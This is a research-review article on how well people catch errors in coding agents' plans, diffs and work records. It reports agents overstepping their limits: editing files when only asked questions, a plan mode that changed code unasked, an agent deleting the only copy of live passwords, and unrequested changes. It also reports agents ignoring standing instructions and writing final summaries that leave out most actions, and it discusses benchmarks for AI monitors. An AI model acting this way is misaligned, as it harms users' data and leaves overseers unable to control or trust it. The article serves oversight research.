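Reviewers can often recognise a dangerous function from a few lines, but they need to know who can reach the code and what the rest of the system has already checked to notice a missing access check. The billing plan that copies a staff-only endpoint has this second kind of mistake, and reviewers could overlook it as easily in the diff as in the plan.

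These counts are not detection rates. Paul and colleagues found the successful reviews by searching comments for words such as "race", "overflow" and "permission", and the unsuccessful ones by tracing known security bugs back to the changes that caused them. The keyword search may have found some kinds of success more reliably than others, which could help explain why defects involving simultaneous operations appear so often among those reviewers caught, even though they can be hard to reason about.

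The number of directories (folders) in a change was the attribute most strongly associated with missing a defect. The odds ratio was 0.76, where 1 means no association and a value below 1 means reviewers were less likely to catch the defect. Changes to many directories usually also involved many files and lines, so the researchers used the number of directories to represent all three. Reviewers were also more likely to miss a defect in a file with a long history of changes, and more likely to catch one when the review took longer or the change was meant to fix a bug.

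Surprisingly, reviewers with more reviewing experience were more likely to miss a security defect. Perhaps they review too many changes to spend long on each, or colleagues send them the most difficult ones. The number of reviewers made no significant difference, so adding another person to read the same diff may not help much.

### How long a large diff takes

A 2,000-line diff takes ten hours to review at Kemerer and Paulk's limit of 200 lines an hour, and four hours at 500, the top of Smart Bear's range. A reviewer who works in one-hour sessions would need four to ten of them.

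Changes written by people are usually much smaller than the 2,000-line changes Horthy described. Di Biase and colleagues cite research from 2014 in which the median pull request changed 20 lines, which would take six minutes to review at 200 lines an hour. At that rate, a reviewer would spend a day or more on each 2,000-line change. Horthy's examples came from one developer, so they may not be typical of what agents produce.

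Splitting the 2,000 lines into ten pull requests spreads the reading over several days without reducing it. Asking the agent for less code would save more time. The founders who had Claude set up their cloud system kept about a fifth of what it wrote, and could have reviewed that fifth far more quickly on its own.

People also spend less time on each review as they go on. Participants in Baum and colleagues' experiment averaged 30 minutes and 3.7 defects found on the first of the two larger changes, and 21 minutes and 3.0 defects on the second. The order was random, so the changes themselves are unlikely to explain the difference. The averages exclude another 37 people who gave up during the larger reviews, so the effect on a typical volunteer may have been greater.

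It's hard to know whether these reviewers were tired or had lost interest. How tired they said they felt beforehand had little relationship with how many defects they found. Anthropic's testers also caught fewer dangerous commands in longer sessions. But both groups were reviewing work that wasn't theirs, and a developer who will have to repair the software may persist for longer.

### What this means for reading plans

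An average plan in Abubakar and colleagues' collection takes only a few minutes to read, but a reviewer can read every word without checking the plan.

None of these experiments timed people reading agents' plans, so they don't show how fast someone can safely review one. Kemerer and Paulk's limit is based on the size of the finished program. Applied to the plan for a 2,000-line change, it would require ten hours of review, which hardly anyone would do. Smart Bear's limit is based on lines of code, but a line in a plan can describe one small edit or a whole new part of the system.

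Length may matter for designs too. Baum and colleagues cite a 1997 study of design inspections in industry, in which people found a larger share of the defects when they had less to review. This is a reason to be wary of very long plans.

A short plan can still be hard to review, because its errors often depend on facts outside it, such as who can reach the endpoint that the billing plan copies. Shortening a plan makes it quicker to read but may remove the details that would remind a reviewer to check those outside facts.

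The order of sections in a plan could matter too. OpenDev's plans begin with the goal and end with the risks. If people pay less attention to the end of a plan, as they appear to with the last files in a diff, they would read the risks least carefully. An agent could put its risks and open questions first, although these experiments did not test that.

Plans also differ from diffs because the agent explains its work as well as presenting it. The Cisco study offers limited evidence of how this might affect a reader. In about 15% of the reviews, the code's author had added notes to guide the reviewers, who then found almost no defects. Smart Bear considered two explanations. Authors might have found their own mistakes while writing the notes, or reviewers might have checked only that the code matched the notes and stopped asking whether the approach was right.

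After examining 300 of these reviews, the company favoured the first explanation, partly because reviewers often argued with the notes. An agent may also correct itself while writing a plan. But a reader who only checks that the steps follow from the agent's explanation will approve the plan even if the agent misread the request.

How carefully people read also depends on what they think is at stake. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, before surveying a larger group about permission decisions. Practitioners said they understood agents mainly through what they could see, such as changes, logs and the model's written reasoning. They checked more or less closely depending on how much they trusted the agent, how important the task was, what could go wrong and how much time they had.

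A short plan makes careful review possible, but a reviewer in a hurry may still skim it. After a couple of revisions, the reviewer may also read only the parts the agent says it changed. If a revised step conflicts with another step, the reviewer has to notice a problem that spans two parts of the plan, much like the defects that were hardest to find in code.

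## How well people judge an agent's plan and its finished work

Most research on inspections and code review concerns work that people wrote for other people. Since 2025, a few experiments have directly studied how well people judge an AI agent's plans and finished work.

### An experiment with six everyday tasks

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people working with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights. The agent wrote a numbered plan and then carried it out in a simulation, turning each main step into a single action. About half the participants could edit the plan before the agent carried it out. About half, chosen separately, went through the work step by step and could approve, correct or replace each action. This made four groups, who could change the plan, the actions, both or neither. All participants said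 whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct result.

Three of the agent's plans were correct and three had a flaw. In the currency task, the user wanted to buy euros and also sell dollars, but the plan put both transactions under one main step. Since the agent took only one action per step, it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. In a task about paying off a credit card, the plan had no step for looking up the full card number, although the user had given only the last five digits. The plan for booking a television repair ended with a step that matched none of the agent's available actions, and in the researchers' example, the agent responded by requesting the repair a second time.

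Only 3% to 27% of participants' trust judgements were right when the original plan was flawed, depending on the task and the group, compared with 75% to 97% when it was correct. Participants mostly trusted whatever they saw, so the higher figures don't show that they were good at recognising sound plans. The table covers participants who couldn't edit the plans, so everyone was judging the same text. The last column gives the results when the agent also worked unattended.

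| Task | Flaw in the plan | Participants who trusted it | Correct results, unattended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Two transactions in one step | 80–89% | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | No step to find the full card number | 79–89% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | A final step the agent can't carry out | 90–97% | 44% |
| Set alarms | None | 94–97% | 95% |
| Book flights | None | 84–87% | 98% |
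| Plan a trip to Japan | None | 81% | 6% |

On average, these participants trusted 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the correct ones. The flawed plans were for the tasks that people in a pilot study had considered riskier, so we might expect readers to be more cautious about them.

The low scores partly reflect how the study counted answers. The credit card plan usually led to a correct result despite its flaw, so trusting it was reasonable but counted as a mistake. The currency task is a clearer failure, because the plan never worked unattended and at least 80% of these participants trusted it. But to see that flaw, participants had to remember from a short tutorial that the agent took one action per step.

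The participants were members of the public who had signed up for online studies, and none of the tasks involved code. A developer who knows the project and the agent would probably judge a coding plan better. But the currency flaw is like the copied staff-only endpoint in the billing plan, because a reader can object to either only if they know a fact the plan leaves out.

### What editing and stepping through changed

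In the study by He and colleagues, 104 of the 121 participants who could edit the plans changed at least one, but on average their edits made the plans slightly worse. The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5. The three correct plans started at 5 and averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing. In the alarm task, the agent's results were correct 89% to 95% of the time with the original plan and 75% to 82% of the time after people had edited it.

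Editing clearly helped only in the currency task, where some participants noticed that the plan needed splitting. Their edits raised the plan's average rating from 2.0 to 2.3–2.4 and the share of correct results from zero to 10–13%. Few people repaired the plan, even with an editing tool and a tutorial.

Participants deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times. Some complained that the plans were too detailed, and they may have deleted information the agent needed. Someone editing a coding agent's plan could make the same mistake, although developers usually know more about the task than these participants did.

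A plan with the highest rating didn't guarantee a correct result either. The agent worked from such a plan in 717 cases, and the result was wrong in 235 of them (33%). In about half of these failures, the agent chose a suitable action but gave it a wrong value, such as the wrong option from a list. In nearly all the rest, it failed to produce a valid action at some step. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early model, so these failure rates don't describe current agents, which rarely fail to produce a valid action in tasks this simple.

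The trip to Japan shows a kind of error that better models could still make. The plan correctly told the agent to draw up itineraries, show them to the user and ask which one to book. When the agent worked unattended, it chose for itself and usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, so its results were right only 3% to 6% of the time. When people stepped through the work, the results were right 22% to 23% of the time, because some participants noticed the wrong choice and corrected it, though most let it through. Nobody could have found this error by reading the plan, since the itineraries didn't exist yet.

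People who took part at both stages had the highest share of correct results, 56% compared with 54% for people who took part at neither, but this difference could easily be chance. Taking part at both stages also took more mental effort. Participants who could edit the plans felt less confident in them than those who couldn't, but were no better at telling which plans to trust.

### Prompts that make readers question a plan

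An editing tool lets people change a plan but doesn't show them what to look for. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers do better if they have to answer a question about the plan before they continue. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI system's work on five writing tasks, such as analysing app reviews and reorganising council meeting minutes. Three of the plans had planted errors: a wrong step in one, a missing step in another and irrelevant steps in the third.

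The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group chose a step and identified an assumption behind it. Another chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group answered both questions, and the fourth only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether it mentioned the planted error.

People who answered the question about assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who answered the "what if" question accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no question. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that either question is better than no question.

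Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a mixed-effects model, which allows for differences between participants and between tasks. As published, it contradicts the main finding, which makes the result harder to interpret. The model estimates accuracy at 33% for the assumptions group, 52% for people who got no question and 58% for the "what if" group.

The statistical model's outcome may be coded backwards. In the raw results, people were less accurate on the tasks with planted errors, but in the model they were more accurate on them. If the model's percentages measure mistakes, the four groups rank in the same order as in the raw results. The paper describes the same numbers both as lower accuracy and as fewer wrong judgements. Until someone corrects or explains the model, the advantage of asking about assumptions remains uncertain.

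The experiment also differs from plan approval because participants saw a finished draft alongside each plan. Each draft followed its plan, so a reader could find the error in either. In separate interviews with 12 people, four read the plan first, five went to the draft first and three used the plan mainly for reference. Someone approving a plan has no draft to distract them from it, but they also can't use a draft to see what a vague step means.

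In the interviews, a prompt about assumptions seemed to help one person who had skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking it. They went back to a step in the plan and realised that the AI system appeared to assume it had information the task hadn't supplied. A similar question about the billing plan might lead a reader to ask who can reach the endpoint that the agent intends to copy.

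That would depend on the choice of assumptions. Participants could write their own or pick from a list that the researchers had generated with GPT-4o, which had also produced the plans. A coding tool that worked the same way would need a model to identify access as relevant here, which the model that wrote the plan has already failed to do.

People's opinions of a prompt are a poor guide to how well it works. Participants who answered both questions rated them more helpful than those who answered either one alone, but they didn't find significantly more of the errors. Participants who answered only the question about assumptions found the prompt less demanding than those who answered both.

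### What the rejection of plans shows

People who use agents for their own work reject plans much more often than these experiments might suggest. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that people look more closely at plans. That seems right, since few people would reject so many plans without reading at least part of them.

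The 39% rejection rate doesn't show how many errors users catch, because nobody knows which of the plans were wrong. Suppose that 30 out of 100 plans contain a serious error and that users reject 39. If they recognise every error, they reject all 30 faulty plans and nine sound ones. If their decisions are unrelated to the errors, they reject about 12 of the faulty plans and approve the other 18.

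Users can also have good reasons to reject a plan that contains no error. Reading it may remind them of a requirement they forgot to mention, or they may prefer a different design. Anthropic doesn't define a rejection, so the 39% may include people who liked a plan but asked for a small addition.

The gap between 39% and 3% also does not measure how much more carefully people read plans. Most permission prompts are for commands that deserve approval, while a plan contains many decisions, and a user who dislikes one of them may send the whole plan back. Anthropic has published no test of plans comparable to its experiment with 1,053 testers.

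The contrast with the everyday tasks is easier to explain. Claude Code's users are working on their own projects, so the result affects them directly. They can also ask the agent to change a plan they dislike, whereas the participants who trusted 87% of the plans could only say yes or no. The rejection rate alone doesn't establish that real users are better judges of plans, though they may well be.

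### Silent defects in finished code

A reviewer can check more once the code exists, including whether it works. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people, most with intermediate programming skills, each use a coding agent to write six short Python functions. For each person, the agent produced two correct functions, two that visibly failed the automated checks, and two with a silent defect that the checks did not catch.

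Participants had a written brief that listed every requirement. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass the automated checks before they could move on, but the researchers told them at the start that the checks covered only basic functions and didn't prove the code was right.

The study has results for 71 tasks with a silent defect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of them, or 39%. They missed or failed to fix the other 43, and in 34 of those (79%) they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. The share they fixed varied greatly between defects:

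| Purpose of the function | Silent defect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Add up each member's charges and refunds | Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 |
| Merge duplicate tags regardless of capital letters | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different in the final step | 6 of 12 |
| Put members in a waiting list | Kept a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Report each machine's current status | Kept the first listed reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 |
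| List who attended each class | Left members out of any further classes they attended | 3 of 12 |
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 |

The ignored refund was the easiest to find. Refunds are an obvious part of the task. If a member pays a charge and then gets the same amount back, the balance should be zero, and anyone who tries that example sees that it isn't.

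The defect in the class times comes down to one character in this comparison:

`next_start <= current_end`

The code should use `<`. With `<=`, the function treats a class that starts at ten o'clock as overlapping with one that ends at ten o'clock, so it combines them. A participant could test several pairs that do overlap, get the right answer every time and never try a pair where one class starts exactly when the other ends.

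Participants' confidence barely reflected these differences. Their average confidence rating was between 3.8 and 4.5 for all six tasks, including 4.1 for the class times task, which 11 of 12 people failed. A reviewer's confidence therefore seems to be weak evidence that an agent's code is right.

Programming skill mattered more. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain. People with more experience using AI agents did no better than the rest, which suggests that practice in delegating work doesn't by itself teach people to check it.

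### Where checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues used recordings and activity logs to trace what participants did in each of the 71 tasks. Most people did more than the study required. In 65 of the tasks they checked the code in some way beyond the automated checks, by rerunning an example, for instance, or by asking the agent whether its work was correct. Most of the misses happened because these extra checks couldn't have exposed the defect:

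| How the task ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automated checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not one that exposed the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, participants never tested for a specific problem. When they did come up with a relevant test, they usually found the defect. They fixed the code in 26 of the 35 tasks in which a targeted check produced evidence of the defect.

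The five cases in which people had the evidence but didn't recognise it are a different problem, because a person needs to know what the right result would be to notice a wrong one. One participant said they understood the expected output but not all of the code, so they accepted the code after running the tests. Another mostly copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle unusual cases. Asking an agent for tests can help, but the person still has to work out which cases the tests leave out.

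People improved after the first three tasks, when the researchers showed them how their code had done. They fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks led them to the defect. However, the feedback also warned them that the tasks contained traps, as one participant said. A developer at work seldom gets such a clear warning soon after accepting a faulty change.

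A visible failure may make people more careful for only a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task that had failed its checks, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people saw the second sequence, so the difference could be due to chance. If a larger study found the same pattern, it would be a concern for anyone who reviews an agent that is usually right, because long runs of good work would give them little reason to look closely.

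Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code, so the difference doesn't prove that slower reviews find more defects. But participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the tasks where they succeeded (62%, compared with 43% on the others), which fits with stopping to read or think. Measurements of their heart rate and eye movements didn't reliably distinguish successes from failures.

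The tasks were short and had no consequences outside the study. One participant said they would check more carefully if the work were serious. On the other hand, each person had to judge only one function, against a complete list of requirements. Reviewers of a real agent's work often have to judge more than one function without a complete list. In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, reviewers who only read the code found about 35% of the defects in changes of a few hundred lines.

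### Reviewing a record of the agent's work

Some mistakes leave no sign in the finished work, so many agents also show a record of the steps they took. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of whether such records help people find errors. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and used an agent that looks up information and fills in forms on websites.

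In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them the agent couldn't find the price for a child and used an estimate, which only three participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the ticket price, and only two participants noticed.

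Participants could read and edit the agent's plan before it started, but a plan to compare annual passes with daily tickets gave them little reason to think about residency. The agent had to decide about residency when it reached a checkbox on the aquarium's website. The researchers write that many of an agent's assumptions arise at points like this, which nobody can predict while planning. A coding agent is in the same position when it discovers that a system is slow only after running the tests.

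The second study compared three summaries of the record: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised that it was wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the list. This isn't a fair comparison, because each summary was used for different tasks.

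Participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical" and concluded that the answer must be right. A person approving a plan could easily make the same mistake, because they have little to go on except whether the steps seem logical.

For the third study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record, linked each item to its evidence, and compared this display with the ordinary record. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% without it, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The study's averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, so the new one didn't help them find more errors.

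It did help them find errors faster, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But it also made them more confident when they accepted a wrong answer: they rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6 without it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside the requirements contributed to this. The researchers had filled in the ticks from the agent's account of its work, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. A coding tool that ticks off the steps of a plan could mislead its users in the same way.

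Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a more encouraging result in *From Review to Reuse*. They built a tool that turns an agent's completed work into a diagram of its operations and how they connect. Twenty regular users of agents reviewed tasks in which either the original request or the agent's work contained an error. They understood the work better and found more of the errors with the diagram than when they relied on the prompt. Some of these errors were hard or impossible to recognise from the final output.

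The two studies may disagree because they made different comparisons. In the study of requirement lists, participants had the full record of actions and screenshots with or without the new display, so it mainly rearranged what they could already see. The diagram seems to have added more, because it encouraged people to look at the process when they might otherwise have checked only the result. With so few participants, chance could also explain some of the difference.

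The diagram helped mainly when people compared several sources of evidence. For a coding task, that could mean reading the diff, checking which commands the agent ran and trying the finished feature. Comparing the diff with the plan adds less, because the agent wrote both and may have misunderstood the task in the same way each time.

### The missing comparison between plans and diffs

None of these experiments showed the same errors to one group in plans and to another in diffs. People distrusted only about 13% of the flawed everyday plans, and programmers fixed 39% of the silent defects in finished code. These rates are not directly comparable, because the errors, tasks and participants were all different and the programmers could run the code to see what it did.

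The study of everyday tasks comes closest, because its participants could intervene in both the plan and the work that followed. But the flaws in the plans differed from the errors that arose later. Ghosh and colleagues put the same error in a plan and in the draft based on it, but they showed every participant both.

The older inspection records don't show how well people read plans. IBM's pilot team caught 22% of errors in designs, but that is a share of all errors, including those introduced later. A fair test would have to count those later errors separately.

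Such a test might use errors like those in the billing endpoint. Two of them, the copied staff-only endpoint and the use of today's price plan instead of the next one, could appear in both a plan and a diff. Researchers could randomly assign developers to read one or the other and count how many find each error. The stored price plan error would appear only in the diff, so it would show what approving the plan leaves for later checks to catch. Some plans and diffs would need to have no errors, because otherwise a reader could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

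The test would also have to control for time, because a developer might find more errors in a diff only because they spent an hour on it and five minutes on the plan. If every group had the same total time and one group divided it between the plan and the diff, the test would show whether reading the plan first helps more than spending that time on the code.

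## Whether agents carry out the plan that was approved

Usually nothing forces an agent to follow a plan that a person has corrected and approved. The plan is text in the model's input, along with the request, the project's files and the results of the agent's commands.

*From Plan to Action* measures how closely coding agents follow a plan. It covers 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, on problems from SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. The underlying models were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small.

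The standard plan had four phases: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch with tests. The researchers also ran the agent with no plan and with six variations of the standard one. Two left out a phase, two added new work, one put patching before reproducing the bug, and one repeated the standard plan every five steps.

### How the study scores a run

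Software labelled each action with its phase, and on a sample of 320 actions its labels almost always matched those of two researchers. The study then calculated three scores between 0 and 1 and combined them as a geometric mean, the cube root of their product.

In one run, the agent found the relevant code, patched it and submitted the result, without reproducing the bug or validating the patch. The patch didn't solve the problem. The run scores as follows:

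| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Phases covered | Planned phases that occurred, divided by all planned phases | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 |
| Order kept | Longest series of planned phases that began in the right order, divided by all planned phases | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 |
| No extra phases | Planned phases, divided by planned phases plus any other kinds of work that occurred | 4 ÷ 4 = 1 |
| Overall compliance | Cube root of 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 | About 0.63 |

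Skipping a phase lowers two of the scores, because a missing phase can't be in the right order. An agent that completes all four phases but reproduces the bug before looking at the code loses much less, scoring 0.75 for order and 0.91 overall.

The score for extra phases counts only new kinds of work. An agent that rewrites an unrelated file while patching loses no points, because all edits to the program's code belong to the patch phase.

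### What the agents did with the plan

Compliance varied between models and was lowest for DeepSeek-R1. Devstral-small nearly always went through the four phases in order but often did other work too, such as running the project's existing tests. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan but frequently skipped phases or changed their order. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproduction on easier problems and follow the plan more closely on harder ones.

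A high score doesn't prove that an agent was following the plan. With no plan, Devstral-small still went through much the same phases, probably because it had learned them in training. The reordered plan is a better test, and Devstral-small often reproduced the bug first even when the plan put patching first. A reviewer's corrections call for things the agent wasn't going to do, so if agents follow a plan most reliably where it matches their habits, they may be most likely to ignore those corrections. The study didn't test this directly, because it changed only the order of general phases.

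All four models solved fewer problems without the plan. A poor plan, such as one with the reproduction or validation phase removed, was generally worse than no plan. DeepSeek-R1's results exaggerate this effect, because without the reproduction phase it wrote commands in the wrong format on 349 problems. Still, someone who shortens a plan by deleting its testing steps could make the result worse.

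Repeating the plan every five steps raised compliance for DeepSeek-V3 and left it about the same for the other three models, but it helped all four solve more problems. On SWE-bench Pro, compliance was 13% lower on average. That comparison uses only 31 problems, which the researchers chose because at least one of the models could solve them.

The study has two main limits as evidence about plan approval. First, the plan was a general workflow in the agent's instructions, and no person had reviewed or approved it. Second, a run can score 1 and still contain wrong code. An agent could read the existing billing code, write a test, add the endpoint and run the tests, all in the right order, and still store a customer's price plan without refreshing it. Similarly, the agent in the study of everyday tasks often got wrong results from plans with the highest rating.

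It is still unclear whether written plans improve work in real projects. Abubakar and colleagues suggest comparing how often developers undo changes made with a plan file and changes made without one.

### Newer models and plans for particular tasks

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested a closer equivalent of plan mode. The model wrote a plan for its task, and an agent running on the same model then worked with that plan in its context. The researchers counted the plan as followed if every step they could check happened in the planned order, even if the agent did other things in between.

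On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept to its plan in 25% of runs, Qwen3.6-35B in 24% and Gemma-4-26B in 12%. On WebArena, a set of website tasks, the same models kept to their plans between 42% and 68% of the time.

A single missing step makes the whole run a failure, so these low figures don't mean that the agents ignored their plans. An agent that completes each step correctly 80% of the time, regardless of the others, would keep a five-step plan in 33% of runs and a ten-step plan in 11%. The results roughly follow this pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, the three models kept 13% to 26% of plans with four or five steps and 4% to 16% of those with six or seven.

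Oota and colleagues also built programs that control the order of the work, to keep the agent from drifting away from the plan. The programs raised the share of SWE-bench problems solved from 36% to 44%. The arrangement that did best also divides the work among several helper agents, so keeping to the plan may not explain the whole improvement. All three models are smaller or cheaper ones, and the strongest agents may keep to their plans more often.

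### Sensible adaptations and forgotten steps

Some departures from a plan are improvements. If the billing plan names a file for the new endpoint, but the agent finds that the project now defines its endpoints in another file, the agent should edit that file instead and mention the change.

*From Plan to Action* found cases in which skipping a step helped. When told to reproduce a bug first, some agents wrote a faulty test, then kept changing the code but could not make the test pass. Without the plan, they skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. The researchers warn that some of these models may have seen the solutions in training, but the cases still show why perfect compliance would be a poor goal.

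A forgotten step is different because the agent has no good reason for leaving it out. For example, it might finish the billing endpoint and its tests but never update the technical description. Repeating the plan helps, which suggests that agents lose track of instructions during long tasks.

Forgetting may not be the whole explanation. Many projects keep a file of standing instructions that agents read at the start of each session. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) checked 2,053 such instructions against changes that agents had made to real projects. Agents followed 54% of the instructions every time they applied, 8% some of the time, and 37% never. If agents mostly forgot instructions now and then, more of the instructions should have been followed only some of the time.

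Half of these instructions applied to three changes or fewer, which makes all-or-nothing results more likely, but the split remained among instructions that applied to at least five. The researchers also examined a sample of the checking scripts and found that 29% didn't test the instruction correctly.

Many instructions were impossible to check this way because following them leaves no trace in the files. Voria and colleagues give the example of running a linter, a tool that looks for style problems and likely mistakes. Running all existing tests as a step in a plan also leaves no trace in the files, so a reviewer has to look at the record of the agent's commands or run the tests again.

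### Added actions

An agent can also complete every step of a plan and do work that wasn't in it. While adding the billing endpoint, it might tidy up the existing subscription endpoint and change its behaviour. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found such additions by agents that otherwise appeared to finish their tasks. On coding tasks, agents made unintended changes to the body of the code in up to 59% of cases and created unrequested files in up to 10%.

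Agents sometimes change files when the user has only asked questions. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway and had an AI model continue in the user's place. In one version of the test, the simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions. GPT-5.6 Terra still changed files in 6 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and Kimi K3 in 31. One agent, when asked how feasible something was, replied that it had already "implemented it locally".

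An AI model did the counting. A person checked ten of its verdicts and disagreed with three, in which the agent had changed only comments or documentation. The rates for changes that affect how a program works are therefore lower, perhaps by about half.

The same thing has happened in a plan mode. A user of GitHub's Copilot CLI (version 0.0.411) reported switching to plan mode and asking the agent to check whether a program's logs were reaching their storage service and to say what needed doing. The agent found a real bug and edited the code without asking. By the time the user noticed, the change was in the project's main version. The user considered the fix technically correct but had expected to decide whether to make it.

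Here the agent never presented a plan for approval, so the stop itself failed. GitHub (2026) had announced the feature that January and advised users to plan before building. The next version added a dialog for reviewing and accepting plans, according to NewReleases' *npm @github/copilot 0.0.412-2*, a copy of the release notes. A firmer restriction followed in July, described in NewReleases' *npm @github/copilot 1.0.71-2*. During planning, it blocks the agent's built-in tools from editing the project or running commands that would alter it. The block doesn't cover tools that users connect from outside, so an agent might still be able to change a company's database through one of them.

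Telling an agent what it may touch seems to help. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 500 harmless tasks that each gave the agent a chance to do more than the user asked. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files and the only copy of some live passwords. Claude Code deleted everything, including the passwords.

For some of the tasks, the researchers compared two versions of the request that differed only in whether they stated what the agent was authorised to do. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of runs without the statement and in none with it. The researchers saw this as a measurement problem, since an agent that has been told its limits doesn't have to work them out. But the result is encouraging for reviewers, because a plan can include the same kind of statement. The percentages don't show how often agents overstep in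 ordinary work, since every task contained a temptation to do so.

The software around the model also mattered. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, went too far in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. The other three agents did so in 5.4% to 27.7%.

### Choices the plan left open

An agent that stores customers' price plans is making a choice that the approved billing plan left open, so it doesn't violate the plan. But unless the agent mentions the choice, the person who approved the plan won't know there was one.

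Agents leave many such choices open. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared agents' work on software problems with a checked list of what each plan should settle before coding. Claude Code covered 80% of the points about where to make changes, 65% of those about how to make them, and 42% of those about constraints and testing. Codex and OpenCode, another coding agent, covered less but showed the same decline.

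It would help if another AI model could find these choices and bring them to the user's attention. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, test this with AgentMonBench, a benchmark for models that monitor coding agents. It has three parts:

- SpecGAP uses 100 software projects with detailed task documents. The researchers deleted 484 requirements from the documents and left the code alone. The monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the shortened document doesn't specify.
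- SilentSwap leaves the documents alone and makes five changes to the code of each of 100 projects. The changed code does something plausible but different from what the document requires, and it still passes the project's tests.
- FeedbackTrace uses 100 real sessions in which a user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor sees the session up to just before the objection and has to identify the decision that caused it.

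Sun and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. Each worked once from the original files or session record, and once from a version that grouped related evidence together. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the eight models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Part | What the score measures | Original material | Grouped evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
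| SpecGAP | Finding the missing requirements with few false alarms | 0.12–0.49 | 0.22–0.56 |
| SilentSwap | Explaining how the behaviour changed | 0.13–0.69 | 0.16–0.73 |
| FeedbackTrace | Identifying the decision the user objected to | 0.26–0.51 | 0.28–0.52 |

The best monitors were better at explaining a conflict between code and document than at finding a choice the document didn't mention. This fits the difficulty people have with omissions, since a monitor can compare the code with a written requirement in SilentSwap but not in SpecGAP. The SpecGAP scores may be somewhat too low, because a monitor could lose points for reporting a real gap that the researchers hadn't created.

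FeedbackTrace is the closest of the three to real oversight, but the best score on it was only about 0.5. It also leaves out decisions that no user noticed, where a monitor would be most useful. Long sessions made the task harder. Three of the models, working from the original record, cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions and 42% of the longest third.

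In a separate demonstration, Sun and colleagues added their monitoring method to Codex and tried it on five research tasks. One plan called for improving a system and measuring both its accuracy and its recall (the share of relevant cases it finds), but didn't specify which mattered more. With the monitor, Codex asked the user, who chose accuracy, but it didn't ask when run without the monitor. Five chosen cases can't show how often this would work, but they show that an agent can ask about an open choice while the answer can still affect the work.

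### What agents report afterwards

The summary an agent writes when it finishes may not tell the developer where it departed from the plan. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with logs of what the agents had done in thousands of real sessions, most of them with Claude Code. The average summary mentioned about one action in eleven.

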